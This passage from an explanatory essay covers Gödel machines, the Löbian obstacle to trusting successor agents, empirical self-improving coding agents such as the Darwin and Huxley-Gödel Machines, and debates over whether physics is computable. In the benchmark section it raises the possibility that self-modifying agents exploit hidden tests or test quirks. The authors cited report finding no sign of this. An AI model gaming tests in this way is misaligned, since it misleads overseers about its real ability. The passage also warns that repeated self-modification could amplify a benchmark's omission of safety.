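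Such faults are certain to occur if the machine runs for long enough. A processor that performs a billion operations a second and makes one error in 10^15 operations will make about a thousand errors in 32 years. A fault could even bypass the proof search. In Schmidhuber's design, only a successful check is supposed to set the bit that commits the machine to a switch, but a particle can also set it. Storing three copies of the bit and taking a majority vote makes this much less likely. If each copy flips with a probability of one in a million, two or more of them flip with a probability of about three in a trillion, but the theorem requires a probability of zero.

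Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and he recommends axioms that give probabilities for what each instruction does. An unexpected bit then doesn't contradict the axioms, which only make it unlikely, but the machine can prove only that a rewrite is probably better. The probabilities are also claims about physics. Chips wear out, so an error rate measured in the first year may be wrong in the tenth, and a designer who allows for a wide range of error rates gives the machine weaker axioms.

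The environment axioms involve the same trade-off. A designer who knows little about the world can allow every computable law, as Solomonoff did. Such an axiom is likely to be true, but it makes it hard to prove that any particular rewrite will raise expected utility. The expected utilities also then depend on the prior over those laws, which brings in all the difficulties of choosing a reference machine. Stronger axioms make proofs easier but are more likely to be false. In reply to doubts about using proofs in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber points out that researchers routinely prove theorems about learning in random environments. But an engineer who applies such a theorem also has to check whether its assumptions fit the case, and a Gödel machine has no separate procedure for checking its axioms.

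### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A logical problem remains even if the axioms are true. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, A, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms on faster hardware. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if A proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must also infer "the action is safe" from "A proves that the action is safe".

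A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this step. Under this theorem, if A proves "if A proves φ, then φ is true", then A already proves φ. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent can prove this itself. But the purpose of building a better reasoner is to find proofs that its builder has not found.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Gödel's proof of his incompleteness theorem. Suppose A proves "if A proves φ, then φ". Gödel's technique provides a sentence L that is equivalent to "if A proves L, then φ".

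1. If A proves L, then it also proves the equivalent statement, "if A proves L, then φ".
2. If A proves L, it can also verify that proof, so it proves "A proves L". Combining this with step 1, A proves φ.
3. A can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if A proves L, then A proves φ". With the initial assumption, it follows that A proves "if A proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so A proves L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

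If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

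Schmidhuber does not discuss Löb's theorem in his paper, but he does argue that later rewrites will not be destructive. The machine makes a change only if it has proved the change useful over its whole remaining life, including all the later changes that follow from it. This argument holds for any rewrite that has such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle makes these proofs hard to obtain. If the new code contains a proof searcher, the machine can prove that each later rewrite will come with a proof from the axioms, but it cannot conclude from this alone that the rewrite will be good. Some proofs avoid this difficulty. For example, a program that only presses a lever forever makes no later rewrites, so the machine can work out everything it will do.

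One way round the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let A₁ contain the axioms of A₀ and a further axiom that everything A₀ proves is true. Let A₂ contain the same kind of axiom about A₁, and so on. An agent that uses A₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses A₉₉, but the hundredth successor uses A₀ and can approve no successor of its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe methods that avoid this limit. In one, the axioms refer to an unspecified number, and each agent can trust a successor for which that number is one lower. Since no agent knows the number, all generations can use axioms of the same form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard these methods as partial solutions and leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

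If the agent is given an axiom that its own proofs are always right, then by Löb's theorem its system proves every statement and is useless. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014) describe how such excessive trust could affect an agent's behavior. An agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its later self will make sure that someone presses the button, so it is safe to wait. The later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that, in their model, simple approaches either allow this endless postponement or prevent the agent from justifying rewrites that are obviously safe. They argue that the problem extends beyond their formal model, since any agent that plans to improve itself must reason about a future version whose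 decisions it cannot fully predict.

### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber came closest in two papers, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012). They worked on the basic requirement that a running program be able to inspect, reason about and alter its own code and state. The 2012 paper is mainly about the many subtle problems this raises. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful agents based on large language models appeared. These agents rewrite their own code but do not prove that the new code is better, so they implement only part of Schmidhuber's design.

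### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with empirical testing. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, an extra tool for running tests may help one language model and hinder another, and no known axioms about language models would let anyone prove which will happen.

Their system works on coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and a body of Python code that supplies it with tools and instructions. The first agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system does the following:

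1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The probability that the system chooses an agent as a parent depends on the agent's weight. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children, the weight is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and 1/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks but has no working children is almost as likely to be chosen, with a weight of 0.047.

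Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions that each lacked one part of the design, to measure what that part contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
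| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent's improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing among them.

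The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system barely improved on its first agent, because one poor change held back all the later ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. Letting agents modify themselves added 11 points on SWE-bench, but the comparison did not hold spending equal. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main comparison versions cost about $10,000 to run.

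The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the original, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0 per cent with the first agent's code to 59.5 per cent with the best agent's. On Polyglot, the same model's score rose from 35.6 per cent with the original code to 36.8 per cent with the improved code. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general improvement, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot is weak evidence.

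### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

An agent that scores well on programming tasks may still produce weak descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2025) therefore proposed a system that scores each agent by the success rate of its whole clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose agent X passes four tests out of ten, and its two children pass six and eight. Agent Y passes six, and its two children pass three each. Y scores higher than X, but X's clade has passed 18 tests out of 30 and Y's only 12. The system would therefore be more likely to choose X as the next parent. It chooses by Thompson sampling, as one of AIXI's rivals does. It also decides after each test whether to keep testing old agents or create a new one, so it wastes less time on poor agents.

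Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. All three started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| System | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
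| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The new system saves a lot of time, partly because it runs many tests and changes in parallel. Its advantage in accuracy is small, since 56.7 per cent of 60 tasks is 34 correct solutions and 53.3 per cent is 32. The clade measure has better support from its ability to predict the best score among an agent's descendants. On the SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for clade scores and 0.29 for the scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses, with each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it. The experiments for all three systems cost about $5,000.

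The claim in the paper's title that the system develops "human-level" coding agents depends on an even smaller difference. The best agent solved 40.1 per cent of 207 problems not used in its development, while an agent designed by people solved 39.6 per cent with the same language model, a difference of one problem. The two agents therefore performed about equally well, which supports the term "human-level" but doesn't show that automatic design is better.

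Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true value of each clade, meaning how good the best agent to come out of it would be, could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every change uses the same amount. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, because his analysis covers a machine with a single lifetime, in which every step of the proof search takes time. Under them, the true clade value is the expected result of each choice, so an agent that knows it can always choose correctly. The theorem shows that the clade value is the right quantity to estimate, but provides no guarantee for a system that estimates it from a few hundred tests.

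### Doubts about the benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

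The audit makes the absolute scores of both systems hard to interpret. It matters less when comparing an agent with its ancestor, because both use the same language model and are scored on the same faulty tests. A code change could still raise the score by fitting quirks of the tests or helping the model use memorised solutions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes improvements also receives the benchmark's hidden tests for the problem the agent failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that an agent had exploited this.

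Because of concerns about contamination, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) also tested their best agent on a more recent benchmark, SWE-Bench-Live, in the conference version of their paper. It solved 27.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 24.7 per cent for the previous leader. This suggests that the agent has not merely adapted to the older benchmark, but it does not show how much the self-modification helped. Measuring that would require testing the first agent on the same tasks with the same model.

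### Successors in 2026

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places both systems in a line of work that began with the Gödel Agent, a program that changes its own code in memory while it runs. The survey also includes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools while working on a programming problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because its task is programming. An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself, but getting better at writing poetry would not have that effect. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction by combining the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements into one program that can edit all of itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for deciding what to improve was fixed.

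Their system matched the gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Some agents gave themselves a permanent memory and a record of which changes had worked. When Zhang and colleagues moved agents from these last two tasks to grading mathematics answers, the agents were still good at producing improved versions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the code that proposes improvements. This is better evidence of learning to improve than a rising score on a single benchmark. However, the language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

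*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) tries instead to recover Schmidhuber's guarantee. It defines a self-improving program for language models and claims to prove that the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, so that the global optimality theorem applies. The equivalence requires someone to supply axioms and a utility function, which the program can read but not change. The axioms about the hardware and the environment must still be true, and for a language model, nobody knows how to write axioms strong enough to prove that an edit will help.

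### What testing replaces

A Gödel machine with true axioms never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. By contrast, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, only 51.3 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. The changes that disabled the others did little harm because the parents remained in the archive and all the agents ran in a sandbox, which kept them from affecting other systems.

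Testing also doesn't compare a change with future alternatives. A test measures how well a new agent performs now, and even the clade score is estimated from past descendants. No theorem implies that making the chosen change is better than continuing to search, or that later changes will preserve what the designer wanted. Schmidhuber's machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better by the standard of the old one. The tested systems keep their benchmark fixed, which prevents an agent from choosing an easier goal, but the benchmark covers only some of what the designer cares about. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse with each generation.

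But unlike a proof, a test needs no axioms about the hardware or the language model. It runs the new code on the real computer, including any faults it has, so it avoids both the risk of false axioms and the Löbian obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine found improvements that nobody could have proved in advance, which counts against Schmidhuber's view that people can do little without a proof.

Testing works for these systems because a programming task can start over for each agent. Schmidhuber preferred proofs because an agent with a single life cannot repeat its trials.

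## The assumption that physics is computable

The priors of Solomonoff induction and AIXI cover only computable laws, and the designer of a Gödel machine may write the same restriction into its axioms. Whether nature respects it is a question about physics, and the answer depends on what "computable" is supposed to cover. Theorists of universal learning rely on four different assumptions:

1. Computable prediction. Every method of prediction that a person or machine can use is computable.
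2. Computable law. A program can calculate the probability of any finite record of observations, to any desired precision.
3. Limit-computable history. A program can print the whole history of the world, if it may go back and correct each bit a finite number of times.
4. Zuse's thesis. The universe is itself a deterministic computation.

Computable prediction is the weakest assumption, since it concerns only predictors and places no constraint on nature. Zuse's thesis is the strongest, since it implies the other three assumptions if the computation starts from a state with a finite description.

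Schmidhuber calls the assumption that the history is limit-computable "stronger and more radical" than Solomonoff's assumption that the law is computable. It is stronger in that it excludes true chance. An endless series of fair coin tosses has a computable law, because every record of *n* tosses has probability 2^(−*n*), but almost certainly no program prints the series, even if it can revise earlier bits. In another respect, the assumption allows more than Solomonoff's. Take the string whose *n*th bit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 otherwise. A program can print it in the limit by writing 0s everywhere and changing a bit to 1 when the corresponding program halts. Yet the string is incomputable, and so is the law that gives it probability one.

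| Result | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as any usable predictor | Computable prediction |
| Solomonoff induction converges to the true probabilities | Computable law |
| AIXI learns to predict the reward from its own policy | Computable law for the world's responses |
| Schmidhuber's broader priors favour simple universes | Limit-computable history and probabilities |
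| The Speed Prior leads to predictions about physics | Zuse's thesis and limited computing resources |

A Gödel machine needs only true axioms, which may or may not include one of these assumptions.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate every physically possible process, is a separate claim. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, discuss three versions:

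- The modest version holds that no physical computer can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.
- The bold version holds that a Turing machine can simulate the behaviour of any physical system to any desired precision.
- The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about that behaviour, such as whether the solar system is stable.

The thesis stated above, which is the bold version, does not imply that the world's law is computable, because a simulator receives the starting state as input and a learner does not. For example, a dial's hand might double its angle from the top every second while an observer notes which half of the dial it is in. The notes give the hand's starting position, as a fraction of a full turn, one binary digit at a time. Given enough of those digits, a Turing machine can simulate the dial for any length of time. But if the digits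 encode which programs halt, no program can generate the observer's notes.

The thesis could also be false without harming a learner. An incomputable process in a distant galaxy would refute it, but if a learner never received data from that process, the data it did receive could still follow a computable law. Genewein and colleagues need the thesis for a broader claim that AIXI's optimality covers every physically realisable environment. They describe the thesis as widely accepted, though not entirely undisputed.

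The logician Robin Gandy proved part of the thesis in 1980. He considered deterministic machines made of discrete parts, with a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed for signals, so each part can respond to only a limited number of neighbours in one step. Gandy proved that no such machine can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

Copeland and colleagues argue that a pair of computers could be an exception to this proof. General relativity allows spacetimes in which one computer, the runner, has infinite time to work while only an hour passes for another, the observer. The runner executes a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If the hour passes without a signal, the observer knows that the program never halts, which no Turing machine can establish in general. Gandy's proof assumes that each stage of a machine follows from the stage before, but a runner that never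 halts has no last stage. Some researchers propose using a huge, slowly rotating black hole, while others argue that the arrangement faces serious physical problems. If it worked, it would refute the thesis. It would also refute Solomonoff's premise for a learner that received the observer's answers, because those answers would follow no computable law.

### Whether the universe is a computer

Konrad Zuse, who built the first working program-controlled general-purpose digital computer in 1941, proposed in a 1969 book that the universe is a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rules. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell switches on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. These rules can produce large patterns that move, reproduce and work as universal Turing machines. Zuse thought that particles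 might be patterns of this kind.

Copeland and colleagues believe that Zuse's thesis is false, though they do not claim to have refuted it. Its defenders have to show that all known physics could emerge from one computation, find evidence that the computation exists, and, hardest of all, explain what carries it out. Someone can play the Game of Life with counters on a board, but the counters cannot emerge from the game. Likewise, if everything in physics emerges from a computation, nothing in physics can be the hardware that runs it. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests that abstract mathematical objects could run the computation. Copeland and colleagues reply that a computation is a series of changes, and such objects never change.

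This dispute makes no difference to universal learning. A planet's orbit can be computable without the planet running a program, and a predictor would receive the same data either way.

### Could anyone write down an incomputable law?

Schmidhuber gives a short argument for the computable law. If it were false, he writes, "we could not even formally specify the environment", let alone write scientific papers about it. The argument has three steps:

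1. A scientific theory is a finite text.
2. A finite text can specify only a computable law.
3. Science may therefore assume that the world's law is computable.

Step 1 is sound, but step 2 is false as it stands. "The *n*th bit is 1 if the *n*th program halts" is a finite text that specifies an incomputable string. Three years earlier, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber had himself called something formally describable if a program can print it in the limit, and noted that this is less restrictive than computability. Step 3 draws a conclusion about what exists from what people can write. There are only countably many finite texts but uncountably many probability laws, so most laws have no finite description. Schmidhuber accepts this and calls his assumption "a major inductive bias".

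The argument does support a rule about which laws to consider. A scientist loses little by considering only laws that someone could state, and a computer can use only laws whose predictions it can calculate. This rule assumes only that predictions are computable, which is much weaker than assuming that the laws of physics are computable.

Schmidhuber also argues that physics has never needed anything incomputable. Physicists write about continuous real numbers, but every proof they have produced consists of finitely many symbols. He cites the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which says that any theory in first-order logic with an uncountable model, such as the real numbers, also has a countable one. But a countable set can still be incomputable, and the set of programs that halt is an example. The theorem therefore weakens one reason to think physics is incomputable, but gives no reason to think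 it is computable.

No finite experiment can settle whether physics is computable. Any finite record is consistent with a computable law, because some program prints it, but it is also consistent with an incomputable continuation.

### Hutter's theory of everything

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) starts from a problem with theories that cover too much. Writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a row produces a string that contains every finite binary pattern, including a complete digital record of our universe if that record is finite. A tiny program can print this string, but the program predicts nothing because nobody knows where in the string the record is.

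Hutter therefore adds a second program, which locates the observer in the universe and extracts what the observer sees. A complete theory consists of both programs, and the best theory is the pair with the smallest total length that reproduces all the observations so far. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. Picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes another 75 bits, the Earth 3 bits and one living person 33 bits. These 111 bits are negligible compared with the 160,000 for the physics, so a theory that describes a vast universe is still a good one, even with the extra bits needed to locate ourselves in it. For the string of binary numbers, by contrast, the location would have to contain the entire record of the universe.

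The theory makes five assumptions: the observer's experience is a single growing string of bits, an objective world exists, a program outputs that world's whole history, the observer is a computable process within that world, and the programs for the world and the observer are chosen at random. The third assumption excludes chance, so it is stronger than Solomonoff's premise, though Hutter also extends the theory to probabilistic worlds.

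He derives Occam's razor from these assumptions, using the same counting argument he had used to derive the universal prior. If one possible future needs a program ten bits longer than another does, an observer in a randomly chosen universe is about a thousand times less likely to see it.

The counting is correct to a good approximation, but it gives every program on one reference machine the same chance, so the result still depends on the choice of machine. It also doesn't support the assumption that our universe is computable. Hutter notes that someone who makes this assumption can't disprove that we live in a collection of all computable universes, since the collection would include ours. Someone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept this argument.

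His direct defence is that assuming the world has "some structure" is as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. In *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe*, a thread on an online forum about algorithmic information theory, fryolysis (2023) doubted that the assumption was so weak. The doubt is reasonable, because a world can have some structure without being computable. For example, no program can generate a string in which every second bit is 0 and the others record which programs halt, even though half of its bits are perfectly predictable. In the same thread, Gabriel Leuenberger suggested assuming only that physics follows a computable law at some level above the most fundamental one.

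### Quantum randomness and continuous quantities

According to quantum mechanics, a free neutron has about a 7 per cent chance of decaying in the next minute, however old it is. If nothing beyond these probabilities determines when it decays, Zuse's thesis is false. The universe's history is then almost certainly not limit-computable either, because an endless random sequence has probability zero of matching any of the countably many sequences that programs can print. This does not contradict Solomonoff's premise, because a short program can calculate the probabilities.

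Hutter has suggested that belief in true randomness may be unscientific. By his measure, a theory that leaves a million fair coin tosses unexplained needs another million bits to reproduce the data. If a hidden 1,000-bit generator produced the tosses, a theory that included it would be far shorter. The possibility of a shorter theory is a good reason to look for a generator, but it is not evidence that one exists.

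Continuous quantities can make Solomonoff's premise strictly false. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is an incomputable number. Then the probability of almost any record of tosses is incomputable too. But Hutter points out that *n* observations justify only about ½ log₂ *n* binary digits of such a parameter, or ten digits for a million tosses. The law with the rounded parameter is computable, and for a nearly fair coin it predicts almost as well. Specifying the ten digits adds about 3.5 to Solomonoff's error bound, and the rounding adds less than 1. The total error no longer has a fixed limit but grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the average error still approaches zero.

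Chaotic systems keep revealing further digits of their starting state. If those digits look like coin tosses, the learner can treat them as chance. Solomonoff's premise fails badly only if the digits follow a definite incomputable pattern. Hutter shows how to encode a continuous space as a string by recording, for every point with rational coordinates, whether a particle occupies it. Any such universe can be encoded this way, but the resulting string need not be computable.

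### The wave equation

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn computable starting conditions into an incomputable result. Waves from a surrounding sphere arrive at its centre together, and their combined height depends on the slope of the original wave as well as its height. A computable function can have an incomputable slope if it contains ever finer ripples, so the height at the centre can be incomputable.

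This is a theorem about an equation, and Copeland and colleagues say it is an open question whether such starting conditions can occur physically. The conditions would need exact detail at arbitrarily small scales, but water and air are made of molecules. If such waves existed, they would refute the bold Church–Turing thesis and Zuse's thesis. They would undermine Solomonoff's premise only if an observer could keep reading digits of the result forever, because any finite number of digits is computable.

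### The undecidable spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest energy level and the next one up. Some materials have a gap, and others have a continuous range of energies above the lowest. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can tell in general whether a material has a gap from a description of the forces between its particles. They encoded the halting problem in an infinite family of two-dimensional lattices of atoms, so that anyone who could tell whether a lattice has a gap could also tell whether a program halts.

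A program can still calculate the energy levels of any finite lattice to any precision. But a lattice can switch from having no gap to having one at some much larger size, and no program can calculate that size in general. Copeland and colleagues treat the result as a challenge to the super-bold thesis, though they note that the model is highly artificial.

The result does not contradict Solomonoff's premise or Zuse's thesis. Zuse's thesis is true by construction in the Game of Life. A program can calculate each step from the previous one, but because some patterns work as universal Turing machines, no program can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do. A learner needs probabilities for the next observation, and these can be computable even if questions about the infinite future are not.

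### Penrose's proposal

The mathematician Roger Penrose holds that the human brain does something no Turing machine can simulate, and that explaining it will require new physics. If he is right, Solomonoff's premise could fail in any world that includes people, such as one where an AIXI robot learns from a human teacher.

Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal method of proving arithmetical statements, a mathematician who knows that the method is sound can see that some statement it cannot prove is true. He concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Turing had already noted that the argument depends on requiring that a machine never give a wrong result, so it does not apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as mathematicians do.

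Copeland and colleagues object that Penrose's argument applies equally to Turing's oracle machines, which can answer some questions that ordinary Turing machines cannot, such as whether any given program halts. It also applies to more powerful machines that can answer questions about those oracle machines, and so on without end. The argument would therefore show that no physical system of any specified kind could be a mind, although Penrose wants a physical explanation of the mind. His thesis is an empirical claim about the brain and could still be true, but Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for it.

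### The Speed Prior

Schmidhuber bases his predictions about physics on Zuse's thesis and the further assumption that whatever computes the universe has limited resources. He postulates that, under the most efficient method of computing everything, the histories that take longer than *t* steps to compute have a combined probability inversely proportional to *t*. That method is a version of Levin search that prints the output of every program instead of looking for a solution.

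A coin-tossing machine can generate the resulting Speed Prior:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *i* tosses, set a budget of 2^*i* steps.
2. Run a program whose bits come from further coin tosses, and halve the budget each time the program reads a new bit.
3. Stop when the program has used up its budget.

The Speed Prior of a string is the probability that the machine's output starts with it. A program of ℓ bits that prints the string in *t* steps contributes roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*. Its length counts twice because each bit halves both the probability of producing the program and the budget. A program that takes a thousand times as long as another of the same length contributes about a thousandth as much.

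The Speed Prior is computable, but it covers fewer worlds than the universal prior. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that it predicts deterministic sequences well if a program can compute them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. They left open how well it predicts sequences that involve chance. They also proved that no program can compute the Speed Prior itself in polynomial time. They proposed a variant that can predict sequences involving chance if a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time, but computing this variant takes doubly exponential time.

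### What the Speed Prior predicts

Schmidhuber's first prediction is that the universe will not grow many times older than it is. If the probability of a computation longer than *t* steps is proportional to 1/*t*, a computation that has run for *t* steps has at most an even chance of reaching 2*t* steps. By the same reasoning, the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−*n*) of reaching 2^*n* times its current age. It is 14 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years is about one in a thousand.

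This prediction requires each year of history to take about the same amount of computation, and Schmidhuber makes an exception for a universe whose early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. When the universe was one second old, the same rule would have given it a chance of about two in a billion billion of reaching its present age. A defender can answer that the question can only be asked in a universe old enough to contain observers. No current experiment can test the prediction.

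The second prediction is that all apparent randomness comes from a short, fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. Each additional bit of patternless data doubles the number of possible records and divides the Speed Prior of each by about four. All patternless records of a million bits therefore have a combined weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). A single 1,000-bit generator that prints its record in a trillion steps has a far greater weight, about 2^(−2,040). Under the universal prior, an additional bit only halves the weight of each record, so patternless records keep a substantial share of the total. The prediction therefore depends on the Speed Prior and does not follow from Solomonoff's theory.

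Schmidhuber proposes looking for patterns in beta decay, for example in the times when widely separated neutrons decay. He admits that failing to find a pattern would prove little, because the second billion binary digits of pi also look random, even though a short program can compute them. Incomplete data make a pattern harder to see, and the laws of physics may prevent observers from making the measurements they need to find it.

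The third prediction is that large quantum computers will not work well. Quantum theory describes *n* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, by 2^*n* numbers, which is about 2 × 10^90 numbers for 300 qubits. The general methods known for simulating qubits on an ordinary computer take about twice as long for each additional qubit, which halves the probability that the Speed Prior assigns. Histories in which large quantum computers work are therefore much less probable under this prior than histories in which they fail. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that machines for simulating quantum systems may work nicely, as may adiabatic quantum computers, which change a quantum system slowly until it reaches a solution. He doubts that universal quantum computers able to break cryptographic codes will work well.

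### Bell tests

Schmidhuber correctly writes that quantum physics, including John Bell's inequality of 1964, provides no evidence against a deterministic universe, but Bell's result limits what kind of deterministic universe it could be. The limit can be seen in a game in which two players far apart each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and answer 0 or 1. If both questions are 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. Players who rely only on a plan made beforehand win at most 75 per cent of the rounds on average. Players who measure entangled particles, whose properties are linked at a distance, can win about 85 per cent.

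In 2015 a team in Delft played this game with electrons more than a kilometre apart, too far for light to cross the distance during a round, and won about 80 per cent of 245 rounds. Other groups obtained similar results with photons. Independent generators, one inside each particle, could not produce such scores if the questions are chosen independently of the particles. Schmidhuber expects a non-local generator, which could link distant events. A single program could also determine both the questions and the answers, so that the questions only seem independent. The results therefore do not refute Zuse's thesis, but if the universe is a cellular automaton in which influences pass only between neighbouring cells, no faster than light, the questions cannot be independent of the particles.

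Finding the generator would be a greater upset than Schmidhuber suggests, because it would allow information to be sent faster than light if the players' questions are chosen freely. To win more than 75 per cent of the rounds, the generator must sometimes make one player's answer depend on the other player's question. Anyone who could predict its output would know when this was about to happen, and could work out the distant question from the nearby answer. To be consistent with relativity, the generator would have to remain unpredictable to everyone in the universe, so Schmidhuber's prediction might never be confirmed even if it were true.

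### Quantum error correction

Evidence from quantum computers counts more directly against the Speed Prior. Qubits are so easily disturbed that a long calculation has to spread each unit of information over many of them and keep correcting errors. This helps only if errors are rare enough to begin with, because otherwise adding qubits increases the error rate.

In 2024 a team at Google reported that its 105-qubit chip, Willow, had passed this threshold. Each time the team enlarged the error-correcting code, from 3 by 3 qubits to 5 by 5 and then 7 by 7, the error rate fell by about half. The largest version preserved information for more than twice as long as the best single qubit on the chip. One would expect the opposite if larger machines were bound to fail.

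The result is still an imperfect test of Schmidhuber's prediction, because ordinary computers can efficiently simulate the main operations of error correction, so a universe with limited computing resources could run them too. Google also used the same chip to run random circuits, for which no efficient simulation is known, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10^25 years to match them. Such estimates are provisional, since programmers later found much faster ways to simulate a similar experiment from 2019. Schmidhuber's derivation assumes that an efficient general simulation is impossible, which nobody has proved.

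Breaking the codes he has in mind would take a much larger machine. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that factoring a 2,048-bit number would require just under a million physical qubits running for less than a week. The prediction is therefore still open in 2026, although the trend in error rates favours those who expect large machines to work. Such machines would not affect Solomonoff's premise, because a Turing machine can calculate everything that a quantum computer can, though it may take far longer, and the universal prior does not penalise slow programs.

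### Prediction without assumptions about nature

A predictor needs no assumption about physics if it aims only to match its competitors. In the thread that fryolysis started, a contributor named Ahmet pointed to research on prediction with expert advice. In each round, a fixed set of experts give their forecasts, the learner combines them into its own, and nature reveals the outcome. Nature may be an adversary that sees the learner's forecast before choosing the outcome. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight.

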